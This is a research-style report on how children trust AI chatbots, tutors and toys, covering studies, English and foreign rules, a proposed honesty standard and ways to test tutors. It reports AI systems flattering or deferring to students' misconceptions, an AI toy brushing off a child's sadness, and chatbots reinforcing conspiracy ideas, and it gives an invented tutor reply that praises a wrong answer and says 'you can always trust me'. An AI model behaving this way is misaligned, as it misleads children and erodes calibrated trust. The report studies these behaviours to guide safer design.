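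Few children say they use chatbots for company, but vulnerable children may be especially likely to. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, reported in *Me Myself AI* (2025) that 16% of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. Half of the vulnerable children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that 11- to 15-year-olds who preferred the "relational" chatbot had weaker family relationships. Neither finding shows that these children believe more of what a chatbot tells them.

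### What children say they trust

When children can choose between sources, they choose sensibly. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Almost all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, and 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. The other 50 children preferred the chatbot to a grown-up, which wasn't necessarily wrong, since many grown-ups know little medicine. The children based their choices partly on how credible each source was and what they believed about technology. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but can't empathise.

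These choices agree with the experiments in which school-age children matched an adviser to the problem. But the question didn't cover cases where no doctor is available or the child doesn't want to ask one. In Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), an interview study that uses pseudonyms, Amira, 15, asks Snapchat's built-in chatbot whether a pain in her stomach is "anything serious". Another participant asked ChatGPT about blood in their urine because they were embarrassed to ask a person. ChatGPT suggested kidney stones and told them to get medical advice if the colour lasted another day or two. They found this "really helpful", although they couldn't tell from the reply whether kidney stones was the right explanation.

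A child can prefer a doctor to a chatbot in a survey and still ask the chatbot at night in her bedroom. In the survey she chooses between two informants, as in a conflict task, but in her bedroom the chatbot is the only one available. Young children in the experiments were most likely to accept what they heard when there was only one informant.

General questions about trust are even harder to interpret. In Ofcom's May figures, 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 said they would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less. We can't judge whether either group is right without knowing which articles they have in mind.

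Ofcom also compared teenagers' confidence in recognising AI-generated content with their ability to identify an AI-generated image. Just over half (52%) felt confident, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to identify the image. About 13% of all the teenagers were therefore confident and wrong.

Even this test covers only one of two possible errors. A teenager who called every picture AI would pass it, so we would also need to know how often teenagers mistake real photographs for AI. Keeley, a ten-year-old in the interview study, worried about seeing something real and thinking it was AI.

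Studies can also disagree about how careful children are. In *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, Rojas (2026) reports that 77% of about 6,000 UK teenagers said they always or often stop to consider whether they can trust what they find online. But most of the children in Ofcom's interview study accepted AI answers without checking the sources. A teenager who ticks "often" on a survey doesn't have to describe the last time she did it, so I would give the interviews more weight if there were more of them.

 

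The two findings may also be compatible, since a teenager can stop to consider an answer, decide that it looks fine and check nothing.

### Seventeen children at home

For Ofcom's study, researchers interviewed 17 children aged 9 to 18 at home between November 2025 and January 2026, typically for two to four hours. Fifteen of the children also kept a media diary for two weeks and gave a second interview. The children chose which screen recordings to share, and the sample is far too small to estimate national percentages. Still, the study comes closer than any survey to showing why children accept an answer.

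Most said that the answers felt relevant to what they had asked. Relevance is a poor guide to accuracy, because a chatbot's wrong answers are usually just as relevant as its right ones. "Iron", for example, is a relevant answer to a question about elements even when it is wrong. Angus, 13, had a better argument for trusting Google's AI summaries, which was that a "multibillion-dollar company" wouldn't put its position at risk. A company does have a reason to avoid embarrassing errors, but this gives Angus little help in judging whether a particular summary is wrong.

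The children treated ordinary search results in much the same way, so their acceptance can't be due mainly to a chatbot's friendly manner. They talked about speed and convenience more than warmth. This suggests that children would also often trust a plain, useful tutor without checking what it told them. Warmth may still have an effect, since people often don't know what has influenced them, and a homework chatbot is less affectionate than a toy like Bondu.

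Adults sometimes add to that trust. Arjun, 14, said that teachers sometimes told his class to get definitions from ChatGPT, but not to write essays with it. Caleb, 9, had a teacher who banned it because AI makes mistakes. In both cases, pupils learned something they couldn't easily have worked out for themselves. Arjun's teachers also made a useful distinction between tasks, though pupils may not keep to it at home.

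Caleb had taken in the warning. He said he didn't like playing guessing games with ChatGPT because robots make mistakes, but he also asked it how to make his gaming videos more popular. In a guessing game he sees at once when the chatbot is wrong, whereas he might never find out that its advice about videos was bad. Although he is only one child, he seems to be more wary of the chatbot in the game, where he has less need for caution.

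The clearest conflict with the experiments is in how children respond to errors. In the guessing game, four- to seven-year-olds mostly stopped following their partner after two wrong answers in a row, but the children in the interviews kept using AI tools even after finding inaccuracies. Suzy, 13, had ChatGPT-style help with an essay and found the result "so bad" that she rewrote it herself, but she kept using the tool for other homework.

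Her behaviour isn't necessarily credulous, because she noticed that the essay was bad and rejected it, as a well-calibrated user should. If a tool saves her half an hour on each of nine pieces of homework and wastes an hour on the tenth, she is three and a half hours better off. In the guessing game, by contrast, a child gains nothing by following a partner that is now always wrong. Continued use is therefore weak evidence of continued belief, and a company's figures for how many children return to its tutor don't measure how many of its errors they accept.

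### A toy that misunderstands feelings

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published the first report from a year-long project on toys that use generative AI. The project concerned children up to the age of five and focused on disadvantaged areas. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they filmed 14 children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio Interactive. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. They also surveyed early-years educators and held discussions with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

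Gabbo often handled feelings badly. When a five-year-old declared love for it, Gabbo answered with a "friendly reminder" to stick to its guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, answered "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. The researchers think this cheerful reply may have signalled to the child that being sad was unimportant.

The toy, Gabbo, also ignored interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. In the experiment by Breazeal and colleagues, most three- to five-year-olds preferred to ask the robot that turned towards whoever was speaking. Gabbo was more like the other robot, which responded at the wrong moments. Children may therefore believe real toys less than laboratory robots, some of which had a hidden person choosing when they spoke. Better speech recognition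 would remove much of this difference and make the laboratory results a better guide to what happens at home.

Even so, children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may simply reflect a vivid imagination. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present, then changed the subject. A child who pretends to give a toy a present may also be pretending to love it. The published observations concern play and feelings, so we can't tell from them how often the children believed what Gabbo told them about the world.

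Goodacre's main worry is that children will take their feelings to the toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. This would also affect what children believe, because the adult who hears about a child's day is often the one who corrects her mistaken ideas.

The researchers recommend limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, tighter control over other companies' access to AI models, and labels that help families judge a toy. They want manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. They advise parents to keep the toys in shared rooms, play alongside their children and talk about what the toy is saying. Talking about it matters most for what children believe, because preschoolers in the experiments didn't consult a better informant who sat in silence.

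### Once the novelty has worn off

A child might trust a new tutor because it is exciting, then grow warier as it makes mistakes, or she might grow fonder of it and check its answers less. The evidence from real use doesn't show which is more common.

Growing familiarity with AI hasn't put children as a group off using it. Forrest reports that the share of UK teenagers who had used AI for homework or coursework rose from 29% in 2023 to 51% in 2026. Only some of the children in Ofcom's previous round of interviews mentioned AI, but a year later many were using chatbots for schoolwork, advice or play. However, chatbots also improved a lot over this period, and more use doesn't mean that any particular child trusts them more.

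Studies of tutors in use tend to measure other outcomes. In *Robot Social Skills*, de Droog, Ligthart and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot maths tutor's scaffolding (support fitted to what a child can't yet do alone) and personalisation influenced the performance of children in the Netherlands and their view of the robot. Both outcomes matter to a school, but a pupil's marks can rise while she still accepts the few things her tutor gets wrong.

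A tutor's errors may accumulate without doing much damage to a child's trust, because she can notice only some of them. Suppose a tutor makes 1,000 statements in a month, 50 of them wrong. The child already knows enough to check 100 of the statements, mostly easy ones, and the tutor gets only one of those wrong. From what she can see, it is right 99% of the time. On the 900 statements she can't check, it makes 49 errors and is right about 94.6% of the time. It would be reasonable for her to trust the tutor more each week, but she would still overestimate its accuracy on the questions where she depends on it.

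An AI system's early replies may also be a poor guide to its later ones. Children of the Digital Age describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, which held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant ideas. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems counted as high-risk. Such replies became more likely as conversations went on, and they tended to reinforce conspiracy theories more than to encourage violence. Dedicated companions did worse than general assistants. No children took part, and most children's conversations are not about these ideas. Still, a teenager who checks the first two answers and finds them sound may overestimate how reliable the tenth will be.

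Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, also looks beyond individual harmful messages. An article on the paper by Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. Each reply might be acceptable by itself, but the chatbot gets only the child's side, and the child could come to rely on its judgments instead of talking to the friends.

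Records of real conversations should show whether children challenge wrong answers, but they are often incomplete. Children of the Digital Age mentions research on young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could read what the young people typed but not the replies. Such a record might show a child writing "that's wrong", but not whether she was right. If she says thank you and moves on to the next question, the record doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

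## Design rules for honest child-facing tutors, checked against the evidence

Officials lack good records of which wrong answers children believe, but they still have to decide what a tutor may say to children. In England, the Department for Education updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, on 19 January 2026. The standards are detailed enough to cover whether a chatbot should write "I think". Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, notes that the update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, and that many of the changes reflect discussions with pupils. Nearly all the rules that bear on trust are in these new sections.

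### What force the English standards have

The standards are guidance, not law. The department wrote them mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges, and suggests that schools may also find them useful when choosing products. They use the word "must" in places but set no penalties. The department says only that meeting them "could help" companies comply with binding laws, such as data protection law and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. In practice, the main sanction is that a school can refuse to buy. The standards apply to products for educational settings, so they don't cover a talking toy dinosaur that a parent buys for use at home.

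The guidance may later gain more force. In November 2026 the government began consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology, which the department would run. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

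In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that existing certification schemes rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent verification of how systems behave. A vendor can easily write a policy against unjustified confidence, so someone else has to test whether its tutor says "iron" as confidently as it says "neon". Davies suspects that many tools now in schools wouldn't meet the new standards.

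### Eight rules and the evidence for them

The Education Secretary justified the rules against human-like products by arguing that AI which mimics our social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*). She said that research confirms this. But the research so far concerns how close adolescents feel to such chatbots and how much they say they trust them, not whether they believe more of the chatbots' mistakes.

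The table compares eight of the department's rules with evidence from experiments with children. Where there are no such experiments, it uses tests of adults and AI models.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No implied emotions, consciousness or personhood | Adolescents aged 11–15 felt closer to a chatbot that said it cared, and trusted it slightly more | At ages 6–9, children didn't favour a "heart" robot's claims; nobody has measured acceptance of errors | Right to ban claims of feelings, which are unfounded; effect on belief unproven |
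| No "I think" or other I-statements | None from children | The pronoun made no difference to how far adults trusted a chatbot | Little support |
| No names, avatars or characters outside bounded roleplay | Only indirect: adults rated a chatbot's information as more accurate when it spoke aloud | Nobody has compared a named tutor with an unnamed one | Untested |
| No "You can trust me" | A tutor can attach the phrase to any answer, so it can't help a child tell right from wrong | Nobody has tested the phrase | Sound in principle |
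| No flattery | At ages 4–8, most children sided with praise over criticism; AI tutors sometimes gave way to simulated students' misconceptions | The praise was for somebody else's painting | Good but indirect support |
| No deceiving or misleading | Three-year-olds kept following a speaker who had misled them; students of about 17 gave up right answers after a robot's faulty argument | Unclear how the rule treats honest errors | Strong support, hard to apply |
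| No absolute or unjustified confidence | Students of about 17 switched to a robot's answer more often when it sounded certain; preschoolers favour confident speakers | Children under six may not understand a hesitant manner as a warning | Direct support |
| No guilt or fear as motivation | None about belief | At ages 4–5, children avoided sad speakers, so a reproachful tutor might be believed less | Justified by children's welfare, not by evidence on trust |

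The rule on confidence has the best support because researchers changed how certain an informant sounded and counted whose answers people accepted. A tutor can still sound completely sure when it has every reason to be, as when it says that seven eights are 56, although the Department for Education's objection to "absolute, or unjustified confidence" could be read as forbidding this. If the tutor hedges that answer as much as one about the Milky Way, the child loses a cue she could have used to decide which answer to check.

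The rule against "I think" may conflict with the rule on confidence, because people often use "I think" to hedge. "I think it's iron" is a weaker claim than "It's iron". "I don't know" is also an I-statement, and it is one of the few warnings that even three-year-olds could use when deciding whom to believe. A tutor could say "This system doesn't know" instead, but nobody has checked whether three-year-olds understand that equally well.

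The department suggests replacing I-statements with wording such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". This wording is useful to a child if it's true. If a language model composed the answer from its general training, the sentence is false and makes the answer sound as though it came from a textbook. A company that followed the pronoun advice too mechanically could break the department's rule against misleading the user.

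The rule on names and characters has a similar drawback. A child can learn from an informant's record only if she can recognise the informant next time. A seven-year-old who uses one chatbot for spelling and another for science needs to remember which one got things wrong. A plain product name and a distinctive colour would probably be enough, without a face or a life story. The department objects to names that "could give an impression of personhood", so it may well allow this.

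The standards list "You can trust me" alongside "No one else will understand" among phrases that could isolate a child. The department is concerned that the child will turn away from other people. Another good reason to ban the phrase is that a child who takes the tutor at its word stops looking for the cues that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Flattery is harder to identify than these set phrases. The department's example is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" "You tried three ways of solving this" isn't flattery if the child did try three ways. Praise becomes a problem when it replaces a judgement of the answer, because most children would rather believe the praise.

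Some of these distinctions remain open even for the people who wrote the rules. In *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford and the department invited the public to invent products that comply with the standards, products that break them, and edge cases that "raise genuine questions" about interpretation. For example, the standards don't mention tone of voice, so a strict reader and a lenient one could disagree about whether a cheerful synthetic voice implies emotion.

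### What the English rules leave out

None of the thirteen sections of the standards limits how often a tutor may get facts wrong. The Department for Education expects products to perform consistently as intended and wants robust evidence for suppliers' claims. A supplier could meet both expectations with a tutor that makes frequent errors, as long as the supplier never claimed otherwise. The department also doesn't ask a tutor to correct its earlier mistakes or show a child how to check an answer.

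A few rules with other purposes help a little. One is that products should remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships, for example with "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this". The reminder also helps a child who has just heard "iron" with the chemistry, because it suggests a second informant. Preschoolers in the experiments didn't seek one out unprompted, so the reminder could make a difference.

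Tutors should also give hints before answers and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a real attempt. This may help pupils learn, but it gives them little protection against the tutor's errors. The Swedish students had all chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most of those who were right still gave way to its faulty arguments. Hints can also be wrong, and a pupil who follows one to a wrong answer may hold on to that answer more firmly because she worked it out herself.

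Finally, the department wants products to log what pupils type and what the tutor replies. It also wants teachers to get reports on how long each pupil uses the product, how much thinking they hand over to it and how personal their conversations become. It doesn't ask for reports on the tutor's mistakes, although the same logs would contain them.

### The case for a warm tutor

A ban on warmth could make AI tutors less effective. The robot Tega's lively voice seemed to help young children remember a story, and most adolescents preferred the chatbot that claimed to care. Even an honest tutor can't teach children much if it bores them or they stop using it. In *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, psychologists conclude that children can learn from AI tutors, especially when the tutors supplement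 human teaching.

Most of this is compatible with the English rules. A tutor can be patient, notice effort and speak with plenty of intonation without claiming to have missed the child. But the objection has some merit. Tega had a name, a furry body and a character, so a version running on a language model would probably break the rule on names and characters unless a school treated story time as bounded roleplay. The best evidence for an expressive voice comes from a robot that the department might not want in an ordinary lesson. No experiment has given a nameless, faceless tutor the same lively voice, and such a tutor might work just as well.

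How a company adds warmth matters more than whether it does. In the earlier example, a tutor gets 95 out of 100 statements right, and a lively voice raises the share a child absorbs from 60% to 70%. Retraining the model to write warmly, instead of changing its voice, might also lower its accuracy. The table adds this case, using the 7.4-point loss on plain questions in the Oxford experiment.

| Tutor | Statements right | True beliefs gained | False beliefs gained |
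|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95 | 57 | 3 |
| Lively voice, same model | 95 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Model retrained to be warm | 87.6 | 61.3 | 8.7 |

Compared with the plain tutor, the retrained model adds 4.3 true beliefs and 5.7 false ones, which few parents would accept. These figures depend on invented absorption rates, and not every way of making a model warm reduces accuracy this much. But a company that wants a cheerful tutor can try changing the voice before retraining the model, and if it does retrain, it should measure the errors again.

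None of this justifies letting a tutor claim to have feelings. Nobody has shown that children learn more from hearing "I love learning with you" than from hearing "Let's try the next one" in the same lively voice.

### Rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it sets a much higher threshold for intervening. Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, but only if they also materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions. The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines, an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges. A toy that only gives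 a child a wrong answer about neon in an affectionate voice would fall far below this threshold.

The Act bans systems in schools that infer the feelings of pupils or staff, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban machines from expressing emotion. EPALE, the Commission's platform for adult education, explains that the Commission considers emotion recognition potentially intrusive and discriminatory. The ban would cover a classroom robot that brightens its voice when it detects boredom in a pupil's face, but not one that just sounds delighted all day.

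In England, by contrast, the Department for Education expects products to look for signs of distress in a pupil's language or behaviour and to alert the school's safeguarding lead where necessary. The EU's safety exception may allow such alerts, but not a tutor that reads faces to keep pupils engaged.

The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator, confirms that the EU didn't postpone this duty when it amended the Act in July 2026. However, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in education to 2 December 2027. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, these rules include requirements on accuracy and human oversight, and they cover systems intended to evaluate what pupils have learned, including those that use the results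 to steer pupils' learning, as many tutors do. From late 2027, EU law will directly address the accuracy of some tutors, which the English standards do not.

In the United States, state laws on companion chatbots concentrate on disclosure and on crises such as suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. A child who practises spelling for 20 minutes won't see the reminder. New York's law also requires repeated notices that the companion isn't human. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a tutor that remembers a child's friends and asks about them might count, but a program that only teaches fractions probably wouldn't.

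In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft prohibited using misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions, and it required a guardian's consent before a service could offer emotional companionship to a minor. These provisions address the worry about expressive tutors more directly than a notice every three hours does, though a wrong answer in a friendly voice isn't necessarily an emotional trap.

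UNICEF's non-binding guidance on AI and children, revised in December 2025, asks for transparency and for explanations that children can understand. But telling children in general terms what a machine lacks may lower their trust without helping them judge when the machine is reliable.

AI developers also have their own policies on minors. In December 2025 OpenAI published principles for how its models should treat users aged 13 to 17, including encouraging offline relationships and setting clear expectations. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Anthropic has kept its own consumer app for adults but lets other companies build products for minors if they add safeguards and disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's policy matters most for schools, because a tutor often runs on another company's model. The Department for Education makes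 the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that the whole product meets the standards.

Of these documents, the brief from the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) matches the experimental evidence most closely. SRCD recommends that AI for children avoid open-ended, friend-like conversation and stick to bounded tasks. Its reasons mainly concern children's emotions, but the advice would also keep a tutor that has earned a child's trust in spelling from using that trust to advise her about a quarrel with her best friend.

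The brief also recommends teaching children where an AI's information comes from and that AI can make mistakes. Teaching them about sources will probably do more to calibrate their trust, because sources differ from one answer to the next.

### A short standard for tutors

The evidence supports a shorter list of rules than the English one, with more about errors and less about grammar:

1. The tutor sounds as sure as its record on that kind of question justifies. If it has no good basis for an answer, it says so and doesn't give one.
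2. It shows warmth towards effort and persistence, and never uses warmth to support a claim.
3. It doesn't claim to feel, to care or to be a friend.
4. When it finds that it has made a mistake, it identifies the false statement, corrects it and points out what else may be affected.
5. It shows the child a way to check that she can manage at her age.

The first rule has a drawback that the fifth can reduce. Suppose a tutor answers 20 questions about astronomy and gets 14 right. Suppose also that hedging lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 23 percentage points, as it did in the Swedish experiment. If the tutor hedged all 20 answers, a student would accept 1.4 fewer errors but also 3.2 fewer correct answers. That might still be worthwhile if false beliefs do more harm than gaps in her knowledge. But if she looks up the answers she doubts, she can avoid the errors without losing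 the correct answers, so a tutor that hedges should also suggest a next step, such as looking the answer up.

The first rule should vary with age. With three- to five-year-olds, who may not recognize hesitation as a sign of uncertainty, the tutor should say plainly that it doesn't know and not offer a guess. From about age six, wording that shows how sure the tutor is becomes more useful, and false confidence becomes more harmful.

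The fourth rule asks for more than an apology, because "I am so sorry" tells a child nothing about which statements to discard.

To see the rules at work, imagine a ten-year-old who is adding 1/2 and 1/3. Her tutor has told her to add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. She draws two bars to help her, gets 2/5 and asks whether that's right. The tutor replies:

> I'm so proud of you! 2/5 is definitely right. I love doing fractions with you, and you can always trust me.

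This short reply breaks several of the English rules, and it is also wrong. A version that meets the five rules might read:

> You drew both bars carefully, and they'll help now. The answer isn't 2/5. Earlier, this tutor told you to add the tops and then the bottoms, and that was a mistake. Any other sums you did that way need another look. Is 2/5 of a bar longer or shorter than the half you started with? What should happen to a half when you add a third to it?

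The praise is for something she did and doesn't imply that her answer is right. The correction is blunt because software can verify a sum like this, so the tutor has no reason to sound unsure. The tutor also makes clear that the faulty method was its own, which is fairer to her and gives her accurate evidence about its reliability.

The new reply doesn't give the answer, 5/6, so it follows the English rule on hints. It also lets her find the error without taking the tutor's word for it. Two fifths of a bar is shorter than half a bar, and adding a third can't make a half shorter. If she sees this, she can use the same check on the next sum, whoever gives her the answer.

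A seven-year-old who asks the dinosaur about the Milky Way can't check the answer by drawing. The best reply might be "It's probably neon, but this toy gets a lot of space questions wrong, so look it up with a grown-up". The manufacturer would have to know how often the toy gets space questions wrong to write that honestly.

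## How to test a tutor for honesty and calibrated trust

A manufacturer can measure how often its toy gets space questions wrong by asking it several hundred of them and marking the answers. But an error count doesn't show how many of the errors a seven-year-old would believe. A full test therefore needs one part without children, which costs little to repeat, and a second part in which children use the tutor and researchers record which of its statements the children believe.

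### Part one: the tutor alone

The questions should have definite answers and sound like questions from children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 language models on KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. One version of the questions gave no sign that a child was asking, while another made this clear, for example by mentioning a school friend. In the first version, 3.4% of answers contained factual inaccuracies, compared with 7.6% in the second. An AI model marked the answers and may have counted some simplified explanations as errors. Even so, a company that tests its tutor only on questions phrased by adults may overestimate its accuracy with children.

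Testers should put every question to both the plain and the expressive mode. If the modes differ only in voice, their words and accuracy are the same. If the company changed the model's instructions or retrained it, the answers can differ, as they did in the Oxford experiment on warm models. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 20 are answered incorrectly only by the plain mode and 50 only by the expressive mode. The expressive mode's error rate is then 3 percentage points higher, give or take about 1.6 points. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 2 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time even if the modes were equally accurate.

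A simulated child who is sad, or who insists on a wrong answer, can then ask the tutor the same questions. Kasneci and Kasneci's test focuses on this kind of insistence. It combines 360 misconceptions in six subjects with three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence, for a total of 3,240 conversations. They recommend reporting a failure rate for each kind of pressure, because a tutor that resists jargon may still give in to a plea for reassurance.

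They count deference as a failure only if the tutor endorses or blurs a misconception, because a tutor is sometimes right to defer, for example to a teacher's preferred notation. Warmly correcting a child can look much like warmly giving in, so they treat disagreement between their two AI judges as a sign that the mark is unreliable. For simple facts, testers can avoid much of this problem by marking against an answer key.

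A tutor that never changed its mind would do very well on a test in which the student is always wrong, so testers should also challenge it when it has made a mistake. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, includes a suitable challenge. The user asks whether the model is sure and mentions that a teaching assistant found something wrong, but doesn't say what, so the message adds no scientific evidence. In a child's version, the critic could be a big sister. If the tutor then corrects 40% of its wrong answers but abandons 15% of its right ones, it is responding partly to the facts, but if both figures are 40%, it is responding only to the criticism.

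Next, testers compare how sure the tutor sounds with how often it is right. In this invented example, two tutors each give 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and each hedges 150 times.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers it hedged | 90 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Wrong answers it hedged | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| How often it was right when it sounded sure | 95% | 90% |
| How often it was right when it hedged | 60% | 90% |

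A child could learn to check Tutor A's answers when it hedges, but Tutor B's hedging wouldn't help her decide which answers to check. Raters should judge which answers sound sure without knowing which are right, and they should listen to the tutor's voice instead of reading a transcript. In the circuit experiment with Swedish students, the researchers meant their robot to sound neutral when it was wrong, but raters thought it sounded fairly certain.

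Testing whether a tutor claims to have feelings requires longer conversations. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes AnthroBench, which tracks 14 human-like behaviours over five exchanges with a simulated user. For nine of the 14, at least half of the cases first appeared after the model's first reply. Once a model had behaved in a human-like way, it was more likely to do so again in its next reply. These behaviours were most frequent when the user wanted friendship or life coaching, so a tutor might pass during a fractions lesson and fail when the child starts to talk about her day.

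Five exchanges are still few for a toy that a child uses every afternoon. If 1% of replies contain a claim to have feelings, and the claims occur independently, about 5% of five-reply conversations will contain at least one, compared with about 40% of fifty-reply conversations. If the claims cluster, as they did in AnthroBench, fewer conversations will contain any, but the affected children will hear more of them.

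### What existing benchmarks cover

Developers can use KORA, a public benchmark for AI child safety, for several of these tests. One model plays a child and holds a conversation, usually of three exchanges, with the AI under test. Another model then grades the AI's safety and seven aspects of its behaviour, including sycophancy, honesty about uncertainty and claims to be human-like. The risks KORA covers also include false information presented as fact.

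Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports KORA's results for models from nine providers. On average, a model failed nearly half the scenarios. The paper also examines which behaviours went with a good overall score. How often a model pointed the child to a trusted adult accounted for 77% of the variation between models, how readily it admitted uncertainty for 31%, and avoiding human-like behaviour for 1%. A parent or school therefore can't infer from a tutor's overall safety score whether it tells children that it loves them.

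Other benchmarks concentrate on general safety. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tests replies to children aged 7 to 12 and adolescents aged 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) includes early childhood and tests whether answers are age-appropriate, psychologically safe and socially constructive. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) reports a "Safety Gap" when models talked to simulated younger users.

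| Benchmark | What it covers | What a tutor's developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues | Safe, age-appropriate answers for ages 7–11, including conversations of five exchanges | An answer key, and a comparison of plain and expressive modes |
| KORA | Safety, sycophancy, honesty about uncertainty and human-like claims for ages 7–17 | Children under seven, longer conversations, and a comparison of stated certainty with hit rate |
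| The tutoring test by Kasneci and Kasneci | Whether a tutor keeps correcting a misconception under pressure | Younger children's topics and language, and cases where the student is right |
| AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues | Fourteen human-like behaviours in text | Lessons, voices and child users |

None of the four assesses what children believe. AnthroBench included a study in which 1,101 adults talked to a version of Gemini instructed to behave in either a very human-like or a less human-like way. The adults rated the first version as more human-like (4 out of 5, compared with 3.25), but the study didn't test whether they believed Gemini's errors.

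Testing a tutor with simulated children avoids exposing real children to harmful replies, but the simulation is imperfect. Human raters judged 70% of a sample of questions from KIDBench's simulated child to be clearly childlike, 26% to have minor problems and 4% not to be childlike. KIDBench's scores also come from a single AI model, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated those scores directly against experts' ratings.

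### Part two: children and a few planted errors

Once a tutor has passed the first part, researchers can test it with children. They need to plant errors in what it says rather than wait for it to make mistakes, because a tutor that is right 95% of the time makes only one error in 20 statements, and different children would hear different errors.

Suppose the researchers write 16 statements about animals and planets, each in a true and a false version, such as "An octopus has three hearts" (true) and "An octopus has two hearts" (false). Each child hears 12 true statements and four false ones, and the researchers rotate which four are false so that every statement is false for a quarter of the children. If children accept the false versions less often, it can't be because the researchers happened to choose implausible topics for the errors.

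The procedure for each child is as follows:

1. A computer randomly assigns the child to the plain or the expressive version. The two versions have the same content.
2. The tutor makes a statement, and the child answers a question about it in a quiz book. The tutor can't see the book, so she has less reason to be polite.
3. Before she answers, she may turn over a card that shows the correct answer. The researchers offer a card for every statement, so the offer itself isn't a hint that something is wrong.
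4. The researchers record whether she accepts the statement, rejects it or checks it.
5. After the last statement, an adult goes through all four errors with her and shows her the right answers.
6. A week later, someone asks her the same questions again and corrects any error that she still believes.

Accepting a statement here means using it without checking. A child who turns over the card to check the false statement that an octopus has two hearts has responded as she should, even if she would otherwise have believed it. The researchers should also compare how often children check true and false statements. An expressive tutor might lead children to accept more errors because they check less, even if it doesn't make any statement seem more plausible.

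Half of the statements should be about things that many children of that age know, and half about things that few of them know. Almost any tutor would look safe if all four errors were blatant, and even careful children would have little chance of catching four obscure ones. The test version should also hedge its errors and its right answers as often as the real tutor did in part one (for example, 60% and 10% of the time). Otherwise, children could miss a warning they would normally get, or get one they would rarely get at home.

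The plain version of the tutor should be pleasant, since parents won't be choosing between an affectionate tutor and a rude one. If the expressive version differs in voice, face and praise, the experiment will show only their combined effect. Separating the effect of the voice from that of the praise would require a third group.

### Consent and the ethics of planted errors

Planting errors means deliberately misleading children, and some people will think researchers shouldn't do it at all. A child can't give informed consent to a deception, and she may remember the error and forget the correction. But her ordinary tutor also makes errors, and usually nobody corrects them afterwards. If an expressive version makes children believe more of these errors, a careful experiment with a few hundred children could reveal it before many thousands use the product at home. That is a good enough reason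 to plant errors if the researchers correct every one and the errors are harmless, which rules out anything about health, safety, real people or the child's next school test.

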